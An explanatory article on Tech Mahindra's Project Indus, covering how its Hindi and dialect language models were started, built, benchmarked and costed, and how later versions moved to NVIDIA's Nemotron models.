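# Project Indus: Tech Mahindra's Hindi and dialect language model and the people who led it

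## How Project Indus began and who led it

Project Indus is a programme by Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT services company, to build large language models for Hindi and the regional varieties it treats as Hindi dialects. C. P. Gurnani, then the company's chief executive, started the project in June 2023 and promoted it publicly. Nikhil Malhotra, who headed the company's research arm, Makers Lab, has led the technical work. Mohit Joshi, a former president at Infosys according to his World Economic Forum profile, succeeded Gurnani as chief executive, and the project has continued under him. Project Indus is unrelated to Indus, a chat app from the Indian startup Sarvam AI.

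### Language models and the price of a Hindi sentence

A language model is a program that processes and predicts text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It generates sentences by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation depends on parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and engineers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Small models have about a billion, and the largest have many hundreds of times more.

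Training starts with pretraining, in which the program repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure shifts its parameters slightly towards the right answer after each error. Fine-tuning then trains the program on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing text. A foundation model is a pretrained model that can serve many such purposes.

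A model pretrained on little Hindi has had few chances to correct its errors in the language. Hindi also costs more to process because of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Engineers build it before training, usually from the strings of characters that occur most often in their data. If the data are mostly English, a common English word becomes a single token, while a Hindi word in Devanagari script may break into several. Providers charge by the token, so the same sentence costs more in Hindi. Analytics India Magazine gave both points as reasons for India to have its own model in an early interview with Malhotra in autumn 2023. Tokenizers with larger multilingual vocabularies have since narrowed the gap in cost.

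It is debatable how poorly existing language models handled standard Hindi in 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Fortune (2023) in June that GPT-4, his company's best model at the time, was "pretty good" in roughly the 20 biggest languages and "OK" in perhaps the first hundred. Hindi is among the 20 most spoken languages, but Angika and Khortha, two of the eastern varieties that Project Indus set out to cover, are not. In *Tech Mahindra Bridges India's Language Gap with AI*, a case study by Intel, one of the project's suppliers, Malhotra granted that global companies did a good job with the "basic languages" but complained that they left out the dialects. The case for a new model was therefore much stronger for the dialects than for standard Hindi.

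### "Challenge accepted"

Altman visited India that month on a six-nation tour. Dixit (2023), in *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*, places the exchange that set off Project Indus at an event organised by the Economic Times newspaper. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in India and South East Asia, asked Altman whether he saw room for an Indian startup to build foundation models, and where an Indian team should start if it wanted to build "something truly substantial".

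According to NDTV, Altman replied to Anandan that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and "you shouldn't try", but that "it's your job to like try anyway". He said he believed both things, then repeated that he thought it "pretty hopeless".

On 9 June Gurnani posted Altman's reply on Twitter. Above it, he paraphrased Altman as saying it was pretty hopeless for Indian companies to try to compete with OpenAI, and answered, "From one CEO to another.. CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". He left out that Altman had also told Indian founders to try. Anandan's post was closer to the original: he thanked Altman for a clear answer, repeated the part about trying anyway, and promised that Indian entrepreneurs would try.

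Altman objected that Gurnani had taken the remark out of context. He wrote that the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, which he still thought would not work, and added, "i still said try!" NDTV may have shortened Anandan's question, since the version it printed mentions no sum of money. In a second post, Altman said the right question was instead what a startup could do that nobody had done before, and that he had no doubt Indian startups would find such things. Gurnani thanked him for the clarification.

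Altman doubted that a small team with little funding could compete with OpenAI, not that Indians could train a language model. A year later, according to Newsweek's *Sam Altman Said India Couldn't Build a ChatGPT Competitor. It Just Did*, Gurnani told a conference in Bangalore that Altman had said India would "never be able to have an LLM" (a large language model), and he offered the first Indus model, which he said cost less than $5 million, as proof that Altman was wrong. Any working Hindi model would refute the claim as Gurnani reported it, but to refute Altman's actual claim, a model would have to compete with OpenAI's.

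### From a reply to a project

As Newsweek reported his keynote speech, Gurnani spoke to Malhotra, his chief innovation officer, who told him six hours later that he had a plan. The six-hour detail comes only from that anecdote, and Malhotra did not mention it in an early-2024 interview with Analytics India Magazine. He recalled coming back from the United States and talking with Gurnani about "how to start the language revolution" while already working on a language project of his own. The two men agree that the request came from Gurnani, the chief executive, and that Malhotra had by then been thinking about Indian languages for years.

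The language project was BHAML, the Bharat Markup Language (Bharat is the Hindi name for India), a free editor that lets students write code in their own language instead of English. In the Business Standard column *Learning to code in the mother tongue*, Sharma (2021) described Malhotra as the project's leader and quoted his aim that future IT students should code "in their own language, in their own way". The team promoted the editor with a month-long road tour from Pune in the summer of 2021. On its page *BHAML Journey*, the company claims about 50 schools and institutions, more than 2,000 teachers and over 50,000 student users. Mahindra, the parent group, was still advertising the editor in *Think Coding in Your Native Language* (2023), dated 10 May, a month before Altman's visit.

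Gurnani turned to Malhotra because of BHAML, but it provided little technical basis for Project Indus. An editor of that kind has to map a limited set of programming terms between languages, while a language model has to learn a whole language from text, and hardly any digital text existed for many of the dialects. Gurnani also told Dixit about an automatic content-writing product called Storicool, which he dated to 2015–16, and a chatbot that Makers Lab had built by 2016. Neither was a foundation model. Although the company had people who had worked on language software in June 2023, no one there had publicly trained a model of the kind Gurnani had just promised.

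Makers Lab dates from 2014. Intel's case study describes the lab's mission as research that benefits both Tech Mahindra's customers and India's economy. Tech Mahindra's page *Innovation, R&D* lists a business chatbot, an app for farmers and a rainfall predictor that draws on the traditional Indian almanac, alongside BHAML and Project Indus. The lab assembled a small group for Indus. Analytics India Magazine's *Tech Mahindra to Launch OpenAI Rival 'Project Indus' Early Next Year*, from late 2023, reported 15 people in the group, and the magazine's interview a few months later reported 14.

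The first model's documentation, Makers Lab's *Indus 1.1B IT*, lists four of them as its developers, with Malhotra first. According to the author notes in Malhotra's *The Indus Project*, Nilesh Brahme, a senior AI research scientist and one of the main contributors, had spent his whole career of more than 25 years at Tech Mahindra, rising from developer to programme manager before becoming lead architect at the lab. Satish Mishra was the AI architect. Vinay Sharma, the language model engineer, worked on text processing and training.

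### What Gurnani did and what Malhotra did

Gurnani authorised the project and later publicised it. He also made the largest claims about it. According to Analytics India Magazine's first interview piece, he said the model could serve a quarter of the world's population. Malhotra puts the number of Hindi speakers at 615 million, or about 8 per cent of the world, so Gurnani's figure makes sense only if later models cover most of the other languages of South Asia.

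His most practical contribution was to ask the public on X for "a bit of bhasha daan" (a gift of language), meaning recordings of everyday sentences in their dialects, which people could leave anonymously on a company website. People responded quickly at first, but the response dwindled, so Malhotra sent teams across northern India to collect data in person. He told Intel that some village elders were reluctant because they worried about giving their language away.

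Malhotra was responsible for design and delivery. He and his team chose to begin with Hindi because it is among the most widely spoken languages in the world, and they kept the model small enough to run on an ordinary computer without the expensive graphics processors that large models usually need. When the model was ready, a copy went up on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under Malhotra's personal account. Gurnani had left the company by the formal launch in June 2024, and he was a former chief executive when he told the six-hour story in his speech.

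Tech Mahindra used more than one title for Malhotra at a time over these years. He was Global Head of Makers Lab in Sharma's column of February 2021 and Chief Innovation Officer in Technology Magazine (2022). The launch announcement, Tech Mahindra (2024), used Global Head of Makers Lab again, while the model's own documentation used Chief Innovation Officer. Intel's case study, in a version from February 2025, added "Global Head of AI and Emerging Tech". By 2026 the company's profile page, *Nikhil Malhotra*, listed him as Chief AI & Innovation Officer. The same profile records a master's degree in computing from the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology and includes machines that talk in local Indian dialects among his long-standing aims.

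### Malhotra's aims

Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that the project aimed to serve languages with 100,000 to 200,000 speakers, and he called most of the dialects endangered. He has in mind a farmer who asks a phone about pesticides, or a child who learns English at school but, in his view, thinks in another language. His concern for such children carries over directly from BHAML.

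Tech Mahindra also had a business motive. In the autumn 2023 interview, he said that building its own model would let the company reuse the techniques for paying customers. He told Intel that Indus was also "a beacon to the world", evidence that a large IT services company could build a language model without starting from ChatGPT or from Llama, Meta's family of models that others can download and adapt.

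Malhotra often describes Indus as built from the ground up, by which he means that his team made its own tokenizer for Hindi and pretrained its own parameters. In 2023 and 2024 many Indian teams instead fine-tuned Llama on an Indian language, which is much cheaper than pretraining. He claimed in early 2024 that only Indus and one other Indian project, BharatGPT, had really been built from the ground up. The claim holds for the tokenizer and the parameters but not for the underlying design. The documentation describes a ground-up model "built on GPT-2 architecture", so the reply to Altman used a design that his own company, OpenAI, published in 2019. Reusing a published design is normal practice and saves a small team a great deal of work.

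Malhotra has been fairly open about this sort of dependence. In the same interview, he said Indian researchers had caught on to the trend of language models, "but we are still not leading the trend", and he urged them to invent new algorithms, since India had the data and the people. He also thinks India must do this frugally. He told Intel that the country lacks the money for vast data centres, so it can become a producer of the technology only by making models that need less hardware. By his own standard, the first Indus model made much more progress towards frugality than towards leading the field.

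### What "dialect" covers

The project has used several counts of Hindi's dialects, some for the language itself and others for what the model covers or should cover. For the language, Intel quotes Malhotra as saying that people speak Hindi in "42-plus" dialects, while Analytics India Magazine's early-2024 interview gives more than 49. For the model, the magazine gave 40 in its autumn 2023 interview and 37 in a report a little later, while Tech Mahindra's page *The Indus Project* and the launch announcement both give "37+". Newsweek's "about 40" languages and dialects is probably a rounding of the same number.

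The figure to use for the first model is 37, with some caution. The documentation repeats it but lists only four languages by code: Hindi, Bhojpuri, Maithili and Dogri. It also names Magahi and Braj Bhasha as sources of text. It does not list all 37 or give the amount of text for each, and how well a model covers a dialect depends heavily on how much text in that dialect it was trained on.

Linguists have no sharp test that separates a dialect from a language, and in India the distinction is partly legal. The Eighth Schedule of the constitution lists 22 recognised languages, including Maithili and Dogri, which Parliament added in an amendment passed in 2003. Dogri has also been an official language of Jammu and Kashmir since 2020. Bhojpuri and Magahi are not on the list, and the census counts their speakers under Hindi, although many linguists place both, with Maithili, in an eastern group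 that is closer to Bengali. Maithili has its own language code near the top of Makers Lab's documentation but is listed among the "major dialects" of Hindi further down.

Accounts of the project use broader statistics about India's languages even more loosely. Sharma's column listed 27 mother tongues and 1,645 languages. Mahindra's page on BHAML described the 1,645 as dialects, and Intel's case study described the 27 as "officially recognized languages", five more than the constitution lists.

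## How the first model was built and how it scored

Makers Lab first had to find enough text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, is mostly English. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.2 per cent of it is Hindi. Text in the dialects is even scarcer. According to the same paper, Wikipedia has about 12 times as many articles in Hindi as in Maithili, and 18 times as many as in Bhojpuri.

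### Where the text came from

Most of the details come from the model card, the documentation that Makers Lab published with Indus 1.2B on Hugging Face. The team scraped Hindi text from news sites, Wikipedia, Common Crawl and *Mann ki Baat*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's radio programme. The current card mentions only "news portals", but a second copy on Hugging Face still lists six news sites, including Amar Ujala, Jagran and Patrika.

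The team also translated part of the Pile, a large English collection made for training language models, into Hindi. It tried three translation models and chose IndicTrans2, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, for its accuracy and efficiency. Analytics India Magazine reported that collecting enough text by hand would have taken years and that translation added significantly to the total. But translated text keeps the subject matter of the English original, and translation errors end up in the training data. The translations were an awkward source for a model that Tech Mahindra wanted to be "deeply rooted in Indian culture", and they included no text in the dialects.

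Field workers collected old books and other texts in varieties such as Maithili, Bhojpuri, Magahi and Braj Bhasha, and the team digitised them. Malhotra sent people to Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and parts of Bihar, where they also consulted professors. He told Intel (2025) that village elders were reluctant and that it was hard to find people who knew both a local dialect and the team's own Hindi well enough to translate. Old books were probably the best source available, but a farmer using a phone to ask about pesticides is unlikely to speak the way those books are written.

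The "bhasha daan" website collected speech. According to Analytics India Magazine, visitors chose a dialect, listened to a sample and recorded a sentence. Tech Mahindra also asked its employees to contribute. Intel counts 150,000 online samples and says they helped train the model, and Malhotra named the site among his sources in early 2024, but the model card does not list the recordings. A text model can't be trained on audio, so someone would have had to transcribe them first. The transcripts may have gone into the dialect text or the fine-tuning data, but they can't have made much difference to pretraining. At a generous 20 tokens a sentence, 150,000 sentences come to 3 million tokens, or about 0.014 per cent of the 22 billion the team used to pretrain the model.

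### Cleaning and tokenizing

The team removed web-page tags, stray characters and personal details such as mobile numbers. Annotators also labelled 70,000 to 80,000 sentences, which the team used to develop a classifier that detects nine types of biased language. The card gives no error rate for the classifier and no count of the passages it removed, so its effect is hard to judge. Makers Lab still warns users that the model may produce harmful stereotypes.

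The team used byte pair encoding for the tokenizer. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the text into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, in this case 32,300 pieces. Byte fallback represents any character missing from the vocabulary by its bytes, so the model can process any input, if inefficiently. Because the merges follow frequency, words that exist only in a dialect with little text probably still break into many pieces.

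### How much text there was

Tech Mahindra has given different figures for the amount of data. A headline from late 2023 on its project page credits the team with 1.2 terabytes in Hindi and related dialects. The model card gives over 500 gigabytes of raw text and about 200 gigabytes after cleaning. Tech Mahindra's white paper with Intel (2024) gives 100 gigabytes and describes this as the world's largest dataset for Hindi and its dialects.

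The token count suggests that 200 gigabytes is the right figure for the released model. A Devanagari character normally takes three bytes. If 200 gigabytes became 22 billion tokens, each token covered about nine bytes, or three characters, which is reasonable for a tokenizer made for Hindi. With 100 gigabytes, each token would cover only one and a half characters. But 100 gigabytes fits the 10 billion tokens of an earlier test version, so the white paper's figure is probably left over from that version. The 1.2 terabytes may have included duplicates or recordings.

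Even 22 billion tokens is modest for Hindi. Inception, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used 65 billion Hindi tokens for Nanda, its 10-billion-parameter Hindi and English model.

### From 7 billion parameters to 1.2 billion

Malhotra originally planned a model with 7 billion parameters. The version that Tech Mahindra's staff tested around the end of 2023 had 539 million, and the released model had about 1.2 billion. He attributes the small size to the cost of hardware, but a lack of text would also have been a problem. A common rule of thumb for a fixed amount of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 140 billion tokens, more than six times what the team had, while Indus 1.2B would need 24 billion.

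The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 22 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The model represents a token as a list of 2,048 numbers. In the GPT-2 design, the attention part of a layer contains four grids of 2,048 by 2,048 parameters, and the feed-forward part contains the equivalent of eight more. The vocabulary needs another 2,048 parameters for each of its 32,300 entries. The total is therefore:

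12 × 22 × 2,048² + 32,300 × 2,048 ≈ 1.17 billion

The 2.35-gigabyte file on Hugging Face is consistent with this, since at two bytes per parameter it holds 1.175 billion parameters. Makers Lab has rounded that number both down and up, so "Indus 1.1B" and "Indus 1.2B" are the same size.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. With 1.17 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens, Indus 1.2B required about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state research body, provided 48 NVIDIA A100 graphics processors (GPUs), in six machines of eight. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second. All 48 would need just under three hours at that speed, or about nine hours at a third of it, which is more realistic.

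Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine that the team had trained the smaller, 539-million-parameter version on the 48 GPUs for "at least four to five days". By the same formula, one pass over that version's 10 billion tokens should have taken less than two hours. He may have been counting repeated passes, failed runs or long periods when the GPUs were waiting for data. In any case, Indus 1.2B needed very little computing power by the standards of 2024.

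### The release

Tech Mahindra had promised an open release in February 2024. The model probably appeared in April, since the file history on Hugging Face's *ProjectIndus* page shows the first upload about a month before 1 May, and the model had results on a public leaderboard by 30 April. Its first model card was nearly empty. On 1 May a contributor called zicsx submitted a much fuller one in *Update README.md*, and Malhotra accepted it the same day.

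The page lists the Open Software License 3.0, which lets others use, change and sell the model but requires them to distribute any changed version under the same licence. Malhotra later uploaded a separate licence agreement, and the card's text lists the licence as "other", so a business would have to check which terms apply. Other developers can run and fine-tune the model because the download includes the parameters and the tokenizer, but they can't repeat the training without the pretraining text, which isn't included.

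Tech Mahindra formally launched the model on 28 June 2024, as PTI's *Tech Mahindra Launches Indic Language LLM 'Project Indus'* reported. The model had already been available to download for about two months, and the launch added a commercial arrangement with Dell and Intel. Dell supplied computing, storage and networking for "GenAI in a box", a package meant to make the model easy for companies to install. Tech Mahindra also announced that it would train future Indus models on Intel's Gaudi processors, although it later developed the next version with an NVIDIA model.

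### Running without a graphics processor

Malhotra wanted Indus to run on the ordinary PCs of small firms and individual developers. A computer has to read essentially all of a model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, so smaller models run faster. Indus 1.2B takes up 2.35 gigabytes and fits easily on a laptop. A 7-billion-parameter model stored the same way would take up 14 gigabytes and run about six times more slowly on the same machine.

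Intel and Tech Mahindra measured an average of 34 tokens a second, faster than most people read, on a server with two 60-core Xeon processors and 512 gigabytes of memory. That server is far more powerful than a typical PC. Intel has also tested the model on its AI PCs, but its case study gives no speeds for them. The chipmaker Qualcomm made a compressed version for phones, but its *IndusQ-1.1B* page now lists no supported mobile chipsets.

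The white paper also reports how quickly the model responded to simultaneous requests. With 10 requests, using two of the server's blocks of processors and memory, nine in ten users would have seen the first token within 1.4 seconds. That wait rose to 8 seconds with 50 requests and 17 seconds with 100. The paper's conclusion gives the 8- and 17-second waits for 100 and 200 requests, twice the numbers in its results table. It also describes the model as impressively responsive for real-time use, which is too favorable a description of a chatbot that can take 17 seconds to begin its answer.

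### The test scores

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, tested the model in English. Makers Lab added two Hindi results from the Indic LLM Leaderboard, which CognitiveLab launched for seven Indian languages, according to Analytics India Magazine. Nearly all the tests are multiple choice. The software takes the option the model rates most likely as its answer, so random guessing should get about a quarter of the answers right with four options and half with two.

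| Test | Language | Task | Indus 1.2B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | School and professional exam questions | 23.12% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | English | Choose the sensible end of a passage | 25.04% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | English | Harder school science | 22.70% | About 25% |
| Winogrande | English | Choose which of two words fits a gap | 49.57% | 50% |
| GSM8K | English | Mathematical word problems | 0% | About 0% |
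| ARC-Challenge | Hindi | Harder school science | 21.67% | About 25% |
| ARC-Easy | Hindi | Easier school science | 36.15% | About 25% |

The English scores are about what guessing would produce. The early card on Hugging Face's *ProjectIndus* page also listed a zero for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The run probably failed, since even a random model would score well above zero. The rewritten card omits both zeros but keeps the 20.07 average that included them. Its four remaining scores average about 30.

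English tests are unfair to a model with a Hindi tokenizer and Hindi training data. A Hindi speaker who knew no English would fail MMLU too, and these scores barely measure the model's Hindi.

The Hindi scores are therefore the relevant ones. The model scored 11 points above chance on ARC-Easy, with a standard error of 1 point, so the result was not luck and the model had learned some elementary science in Hindi. On ARC-Challenge it did no better than guessing. Its questions are ones that simple word-matching programs get wrong, so a model that relies on associations between words can score slightly below chance. Adjusting for the length of the answers raises the score to 24.74 per cent, still no better than chance.

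The Hindi tests are also open to objection, because Vaidya and colleagues found that most tests for Indian languages are direct translations from English and miss cultural knowledge. A model built on Indian sources might do better on Indian history than on translated science questions. According to the model card, the model also isn't suitable for multiple-choice questions, so it may be fairer to test it on the text it writes.

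The white paper includes nine answers that the model wrote in Hindi, several of them about Indian history. The sentences are mostly fluent, but many of the facts are wrong. The model wrote that the emperor Ashoka founded the Maurya dynasty, although his grandfather did, and placed Ashoka's birth about five centuries too late. It called Akbar the first Mughal emperor, although he was the third. When asked which state hosts the Pushkar fair, it answered "Pushkar district" and never mentioned Rajasthan. It also wrote that Jesus was born in Persia and is thought to have lived for about 15,000 years. The white paper measured speed and did not grade the answers. Nine examples are not a proper test, but they give little reason to think that the model had more knowledge than its multiple-choice scores suggested.

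Tech Mahindra describes the model much more favourably. On a company page summarising the project, Malhotra and colleagues claim "top benchmarking results". Malhotra told Intel that the model had "performed well" on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where its published scores are no better than guessing. Its ARC-Easy score would have supported his claim better.

In July 2024, months after the model scored zero on GSM8K, Malhotra uploaded a Hindi translation of the benchmark's test questions to the fine-tuning folder on Hugging Face's *ProjectIndus* page. The upload does not prove that anyone trained on the file. But if the team did use it to fine-tune a later version, a good GSM8K score for that version would mean little, because its training data would have included the test questions.

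### What a dialect test looks like

None of these tests covers a dialect, although dialects were the best argument for building the model. The model card has no separate scores for Bhojpuri, Maithili or Dogri, the three languages it lists besides Hindi.

*INDIC-DIALECT* (Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, shows how such a test could work. Native speakers translated 1,000 Hindi sentences into 11 dialects, seven from Himachal Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh and four from Odisha, producing 13,000 sentence pairs. The benchmark uses these pairs to test whether a model can identify a dialect, choose the correct translation of a dialect sentence, and translate in both directions.

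On the first task, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 score of 4.25 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 19.62. F1 combines how often a model's labels are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. IndicBERT, a much smaller model pretrained on Indian languages, reached 89.75 after fine-tuning. The comparison exaggerates the difference because IndicBERT had trained on 70 per cent of the data and only had to choose among 11 labels, while the two large models had to name the dialect without a list of options. A model that recognised the speech of Meerut but gave it a broader regional name would have been marked wrong.

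The translation results are more relevant to Project Indus. Sharma and colleagues measured them with BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Their best method scored 61.32 when translating from a dialect into the standard language and 48.44 in the other direction. A model may therefore handle a farmer's question in dialect fairly well but answer poorly in that dialect.

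Sharma and colleagues did not test Indus, and none of the dialects they studied is among its language tags, so their results don't show how well it handles Bhojpuri or Maithili. Their study needed only 23 annotators and 11 experts, so a dialect test was feasible. Makers Lab had 150,000 samples from its website and could have transcribed a few thousand, kept them out of training and used them to test the model.

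### What it cost

The white paper of August 2024 gives a budget of $150,000 and a team of 15 people. Six months later, Intel's case study put the total spend to date at $400,000. In his Bangalore speech, Gurnani put the figure at "less than five million dollars", and Newsweek began its report by saying the model had cost "just $5 million". The first three figures can all be true, since Gurnani gave only an upper limit.

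The $150,000 probably covers salaries and data collection for the first model. It comes to $10,000 a person, which could pay an Indian engineer for several months. Computing would have added little even at commercial prices, since running 48 GPUs for five days takes 5,760 GPU-hours, which would cost about $17,000 at $3 an hour. The $400,000 figure covers spending up to early 2025, so it may include later fine-tuning and work on Indus 2.0. Malhotra credited Intel's support for keeping that figure low, which suggests it leaves out the time of Intel's engineers.

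Gurnani also said the team developed the model in five months. Counted from June 2023, that period fits the 539-million-parameter test version, while the released model took about ten months.

Indus was certainly cheap, and Malhotra's team showed that a small group in India could pretrain a model that writes fluent Hindi. The white paper calls Indus "the most cost-effective LLM foundational model ever created", but cost-effectiveness also depends on how well the model works, and a business that wanted reliable answers in Hindi would have had to spend a good deal more to get them from Indus.

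## Later models under Mohit Joshi

Gurnani took up Altman's challenge with six months left in the job. Tech Mahindra had announced in March 2023 that he would retire on 19 December and that Mohit Joshi would succeed him. Joshi joined as managing director designate on 20 June and became managing director and chief executive on 20 December, with a term that runs until 19 June 2028 (*Change in Directorate*, a 2023 Tech Mahindra stock exchange filing). He joined eleven days after Gurnani's "challenge accepted" post.

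Joshi's background is in banking and sales rather than research. He has a history degree from St Stephen's College in Delhi and an MBA from Delhi University. He worked for the banks ANZ Grindlays and ABN AMRO before joining Infosys in 2000. As its president, he ran the financial services, healthcare and software businesses, including the company's AI and automation products. In Business Today's *The dramatic reprioritisation of AI is our big opportunity* (2024), he said the long handover had made it easy to settle in and that he and Gurnani had "built a great relationship". He spoke of AI mainly as a reason for clients to spend more on technology. Indus does not come up in the published excerpts, although the first model appeared on Hugging Face around that time.

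### A "technology demonstrator"

Joshi gave his fullest account of Indus on an earnings call in July 2024, four weeks after the formal launch. He presented Indus 1.2B as proof that the company was the first among its peers to build a large language model from scratch (Tech Mahindra, 2024). An analyst, Sudheer Guntupalli, then asked who the clients would be and how the company would make money from the model.

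Joshi replied that Indus had begun as a research project in Makers Lab, because nobody was selling a model for the dialects of Hindi and building one would be an exciting challenge for the staff. He did not mention Altman. He said the company was still looking for ways to sell the model, but he called it "more of a technology demonstrator" and did not expect significant revenue from it.

That answer was realistic. Tech Mahindra's revenue for the quarter was $1,559 million, and Intel later reported the project's total cost as $400,000, or about half an hour's revenue. Joshi justified the spending by saying that engineers who build a model themselves reach "a different level of understanding" from those who only work with other people's models.

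He and his colleagues later put more emphasis on the commercial value of this work. In October 2025, he told Guntupalli that Tech Mahindra was one of the few IT services companies with the research capability "to innovate at the frontier", according to AlphaStreet's *Tech Mahindra Limited (TECHM) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At an analyst meeting in April 2026, Atul Soneja, the chief operating officer, said that building Indus had given the company the credibility and experience to sell models for particular industries and sovereign models, which a country can run and control itself (Tech Mahindra, 2026). The company gave no figure for AI revenue at that meeting, so it is impossible to tell how much business this credibility has brought in.

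Joshi remains in charge, and Business Today's *How Tech Mahindra's Mohit Joshi turned around the company's performance* (2026) reported in September that the company was close to its targets for growth, profit margins and shareholder returns. Indus is far too small to affect these directly.

Malhotra continued to lead the technical work. Soneja credited the AI work at Makers Lab to "Nikhil and his team", and Malhotra spoke for the company when it announced the education model. It is unclear which of them decided that later models should start from NVIDIA's work, but the change came early in Joshi's time as chief executive.

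### Indus 2.0

NVIDIA's Dhupar announced in *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* that Tech Mahindra would show Indus 2.0 at the chipmaker's summit in Mumbai on 23–25 October 2024. Three months earlier, Joshi had praised building from scratch, but Tech Mahindra based Indus 2.0 on Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B, a Hindi model with 4 billion parameters that NVIDIA had just released. Tech Mahindra was the first company to build on that model.

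NVIDIA had adapted that model from the larger Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15 billion parameters. Its engineers first pruned the larger model by removing the parts that contributed least to its predictions. They then used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large model gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone, so the small model learns faster than it would from plain text. The training text combined real Hindi, synthetic Hindi (produced by a model) and an equal amount of English.

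Tech Mahindra added its own fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can teach a model banking vocabulary, a preferred style of answer or some of a dialect, but most of the model's grammar and general knowledge comes from earlier training, and the tokenizer normally stays the same. Malhotra's team had made the tokenizer for Indus 1.2B and trained every parameter itself, whereas its main contribution to Indus 2.0 was a set of fine-tuning examples.

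Dhupar described Indus 2.0 as covering Hindi and dozens of its dialects, but he described the training data of the NVIDIA model it was built on only as Hindi and English, so most of the ability in Bhojpuri or Magahi would have had to come from Tech Mahindra's data. He gave no dialect scores. He wrote that the NVIDIA model led several accuracy tests among models with up to 8 billion parameters. Those results don't measure Indus 2.0, but they made the NVIDIA model a much better starting point than Indus 1.2B.

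The intended users also changed. Malhotra had meant the first model for individuals and small firms without graphics processors. NVIDIA supplied its Hindi model as a NIM microservice, which packages the model with software and runs on NVIDIA processors. Dhupar named clients in banking, education and healthcare as the market for Indus 2.0.

### The education model

Tech Mahindra announced its next model at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Elets News Network's *Tech Mahindra Launches Hindi-First Education LLM at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) dates the launch to 20 February. The model has 8 billion parameters and works primarily in Hindi. In its announcement, the company said the model would help millions of students understand "subjects such as physics and other disciplines", and that developers could also use it to build AI agents that converse in Hindi.

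In *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, NVIDIA's Puri named Hindi, Maithili and Dogri among the languages in which the model could provide teaching materials. Tech Mahindra said on its summit page that it chose 8 billion parameters to balance performance with a cost schools could afford. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 16 gigabytes, too much for many school computers but manageable for one modest server.

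The team used NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer to generate half a billion synthetic tokens for languages with little text. This is far quicker than sending people to villages to collect old books, as Malhotra did for the first model. But if the model generating the text writes Dogri poorly, the training data will contain errors that someone who knows the language has to catch. Tech Mahindra has not said how much of the synthetic text was in each language or who checked it.

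The two companies describe the model's origin differently. Tech Mahindra said that it had "significantly scaled" Project Indus from the earlier 1.2 billion parameters to 8 billion. The summit page read "An Indian LLM Built from Scratch getting transformed into an Education LLM". Both descriptions imply that the new model was developed from the old one. Puri instead wrote that the model was "built with Nemotron", NVIDIA's family of open models, and that the team had fine-tuned it.

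"Built with Nemotron" is ambiguous, because NVIDIA uses the name for datasets, tools and software libraries as well as models. Tech Mahindra said in its announcement that it was still "exploring" Nemotron for future versions. The team could in principle have pretrained its own 8-billion-parameter model and used Nemotron only for the synthetic data.

The rest of the evidence makes that unlikely. Pretraining a model of this size would take 160 billion tokens by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The half-billion synthetic tokens are 0.3 per cent of that, and the team had collected only 22 billion for Indus 1.2B. Hardware would have been less of a problem, since the 48 processors used for the first model could have done this in about 18 days at a third of their maximum speed. But neither company mentions a pretraining run. Puri wrote in the same article that the Indian startup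 Sarvam AI had pretrained its models "from scratch" and that BharatGen, a government-backed project, had built one "from the ground up", but he used neither phrase for Tech Mahindra.

The education model is therefore most likely an existing model, probably one of NVIDIA's, that Tech Mahindra fine-tuned for schools. Engineers can enlarge a small model by copying and extending its layers, but the result needs a lot of further pretraining, and nobody has reported any. Tech Mahindra has not named the model it started from.

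Tech Mahindra could also publish the education model. Neither company's announcement included downloadable parameters, test scores or user numbers, and Tech Mahindra does not appear to have released any of these since. The model is therefore harder to judge than Indus 1.2B, which anyone could download and test. Tech Mahindra called the announcement a launch, while Puri wrote that the model "is being designed for use in classrooms".

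### Testing Nemotron 3.5 Lightning

Later in 2026, Malhotra and two colleagues, Rahul Marathe and Neeraj Narwade, reported on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as another possible foundation for the education work. NVIDIA had given them early access to the model. Their Tech Mahindra paper, *Hybrid AI Architectures for Multilingual Education*, now described the summit announcement as an "ambition" to expand Indus into multilingual education, which suggests that the 8-billion-parameter model was not the finished product.

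Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Some other layers use a design called Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while Mamba's grows only in proportion to the length, which helps in a long tutoring session.

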